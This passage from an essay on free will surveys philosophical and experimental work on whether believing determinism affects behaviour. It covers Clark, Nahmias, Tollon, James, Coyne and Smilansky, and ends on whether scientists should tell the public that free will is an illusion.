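Philosophers have known about this confusion since antiquity, when it was called the Lazy Argument. If fate has settled that a sick man will recover, the argument goes, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not bother. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who was a determinist, answered that calling the doctor may be what makes the man recover. In that case fate has settled both events, and the call is not pointless.

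In *Don't Forget About Me* (2008), Thomas Clark uses the same idea to explain Vohs and Schooler's results. He distinguishes ultimate control, which would require a person to have created herself, from local control, which she has when she does something because she wants to and it has the effect she intended. Determinism rules out only ultimate control. If genes and upbringing can shape a person, it would be strange to deny that she can shape what happens next. Clark thinks that students who cheated after reading Crick may have thought they had lost both kinds of control.

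The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, who worked on the 2014 experiments with Schooler, argues in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that scientists who deny free will are mistaken about what their findings show. Schooler acknowledges that any harm may come from an oversimplified understanding of determinism. If they are right, the remedy is to explain the science better, and nobody needs to hide it.

There is some evidence for this diagnosis. The usual messages hint at fatalism, as Schooler and colleagues noted, and slightly increase belief in it. But nobody has shown that the fatalism changes what people do, and since the messages have no reliable effect on behaviour, there may be no effect for fatalism to explain.

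Researchers could test the diagnosis by giving four groups different texts:

- Crick's page
- a text that says outright that decisions make no difference
- a text that explains determinism and adds that decisions are among the causes of what happens
- a text about something else

Researchers would then ask participants how much they think their own efforts matter. If Clark is right, this belief should weaken in the groups that read Crick or the fatalist text, but not in the group that read the careful explanation. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group (15.7/0.3²). A follow-up on cheating would need far more people.

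The careful text would also have to increase belief in determinism, or the test would show nothing. That may be difficult, because Schooler's team found that narrow messages usually failed to change people's beliefs.

Clark raises another possibility. If people keep hearing that morality depends on free will, they may treat doubts about free will as permission to behave badly, so the warnings themselves would cause the predicted harm. Researchers could test this by adding such a warning to Crick's page for half of the readers.

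Explaining clearly that determinism is not fatalism may not reassure everyone, because some people already understand the difference and still feel that something important is missing. Clark quotes Schooler as saying that he understands that determinism leaves room for careful, uncoerced decisions, but "simply cannot get [his] head around compatibilism". He doesn't see how a choice can be free if it could not have gone any other way. Smilansky's students seem to react similarly.

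### Can a false belief help people learn?

Most defences of the illusion of free will are about morality or happiness, but Fabio Tollon thinks it may also help people gain knowledge. *Free Will as an Epistemically Innocent False Belief* (2023) uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea that a false belief is "epistemically innocent" if it helps someone gain knowledge or reason better, and no other belief available to them at the time would have done the same.

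Bortolotti's example is a musician, known as BX, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident. His partner left him soon afterwards, but he developed the delusion that they were still together. The delusion may have made his situation bearable and kept him willing to talk to his doctors, who taught him how to live with his injuries.

Tollon thinks belief in free will could help in similar ways. People who see their actions as their own doing may feel more secure and so explore more of the world. They also give reasons for what they do, which others can challenge. He cites a study in which academics rated male applicants for a laboratory job above equally qualified women, and explained that the men were more competent. A colleague can challenge that reason by pointing out that the CVs were the same. Tollon also links the belief to a sense of control, citing a study of people paralysed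 in accidents. Those who blamed themselves coped better than those who blamed someone else or chance.

A determinist could have most of these benefits. She can give reasons and change her mind when someone shows her reasons are bad, because she thinks arguments are among the causes of what people do. The study of accident victims was about responsibility for one event, which is closer to locus of control than to a general belief in free will. Gooding's surveys also suggest that personal control matters more to well-being than belief in free will does.

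Belief in free will may also have drawbacks that Tollon does not consider. People who believe in it more strongly are somewhat more likely to attribute behavior to a person's character when the situation explains it. If the belief causes this, it makes people worse at understanding one another.

Tollon's argument requires that no other belief would serve the same purpose. He considers this its weakest part, since many people manage without believing in free will. He replies that whether another belief would work depends on the person. For someone who feels free whenever she looks inward, any other explanation of her actions may seem too implausible to consider. This modest claim excuses her for holding the belief, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to teach it to her.

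### Believing something because it is useful

A man who is convinced that free will is an illusion may think he would be happier and more disciplined if he believed in it. But he cannot simply decide to believe it, just as he could not believe that the moon is made of cheese because someone offered him money. The expected benefits give him a practical reason to have the belief, but not an epistemic reason, such as evidence that it is true.

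The philosopher William James argued that when evidence cannot decide an important question and we cannot avoid taking a side, we may choose the belief we have reason to want. He also gave the example of having to leap across a crevasse in the Alps, where confidence that he could do it might help him succeed. Schooler finds libertarianism, compatibilism and the denial of free will all unsatisfying, and thinks neither logic nor science rules any of them out, so he appeals to James.

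This helps only people who are undecided. The leap is also a poor comparison, since confidence could help James get across, but nobody gains libertarian free will by believing in it. Krueger adds that well-calibrated confidence usually works better than overconfidence.

A convinced sceptic who wanted to believe in free will could try an indirect method. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave like believers until faith came. The sceptic could likewise read books that defend free will and spend time with people who accept it. But he would have to forget why he started, or at least stop thinking about it, because remembering that he adopted the belief for its benefits would remind him that he has no evidence for it. *Choose Your Illusion* questions whether such self-deception is possible, but argues that anyone who attempted it would discover that there are free choices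 after all. A determinist could reply that the sceptic would discover only that he makes choices, which he never denied.

Krueger asks whether a determinist is free to choose to believe in free will. A determinist can try to change his beliefs, just as he can try to learn French, but he will succeed only if he loses sight of what he thinks is true.

People may not need an illusion of free will to change their behavior. Someone who wants to give up smoking needs to think that she can stop and that her efforts can make a difference, but she can believe both without taking any view on whether the past and the laws of nature fix everything she does. Nadelhoffer and Matveeva (2009), in *Positive Illusions, Perceived Control and the Free Will Debate*, use research on this sense of control to challenge Smilansky's illusionism, the view that false beliefs about free will are largely beneficial.

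Being known to believe in free will might also be useful. Krueger describes research in which people were more willing to play a game with someone who believed in free will, and more likely to trust them. The effect was strongest among people who were believers themselves. It isn't clear whether the players meant to cooperate with their partners or take advantage of them. A sceptic could also get the same benefit by pretending to believe. The trust seems to rest on an assumption that believers behave better, which Crone and Levy's tests of generosity and honesty did not support.

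### Telling the public

The biologist Jerry Coyne would publicise his scepticism about free will even if it did some harm. In *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), he calls it condescending to hide determinism from people for their own good. He compares those who want to with a Victorian lady who supposedly hoped that Darwin was wrong about our descent from apes or, failing that, that nobody would find out. In *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, December 2025), he was still objecting to the idea that determinism is true but believing in it makes people behave badly.

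Thomas Clark adds that concealment would not work, because people want to understand themselves and the research is public. He also thinks it would be harmful, since people who know what causes their behaviour are better able to change it. Smilansky is in a delicate position, because he publishes papers arguing that free will is partly an illusion that most people should keep. He thinks philosophers can discuss this as long as they do not fully take it to heart, but he worries about the growing number of popular books that deny free will.

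Coyne goes too far if he means that consequences never matter. Few people would object if a doctor waited a day to give bad news to a patient in shock. But the doctor knows the patient, expects a particular harm and plans to tell the truth soon. Someone who wants to permanently withhold the truth from a whole population needs much stronger evidence of harm, and the experiments have not provided it.

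Encouraging people to believe in free will is harder to justify than saying nothing about it. A compatibilist can do it honestly, but a sceptic would be telling people something she thinks is false, and they might trust her less on other subjects if they found out. The belief could also do harm if it leads people to blame victims or demand harsher punishments, although surveys cannot show that it has these effects.

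A scientist who thinks free will is an illusion can say so and add that people still make decisions, that those decisions have effects, and that determinism doesn't make it pointless to try. This would be worth saying even if reading that free will is an illusion never led anyone to cheat, because it describes determinism more accurately than telling people they have no real choices.
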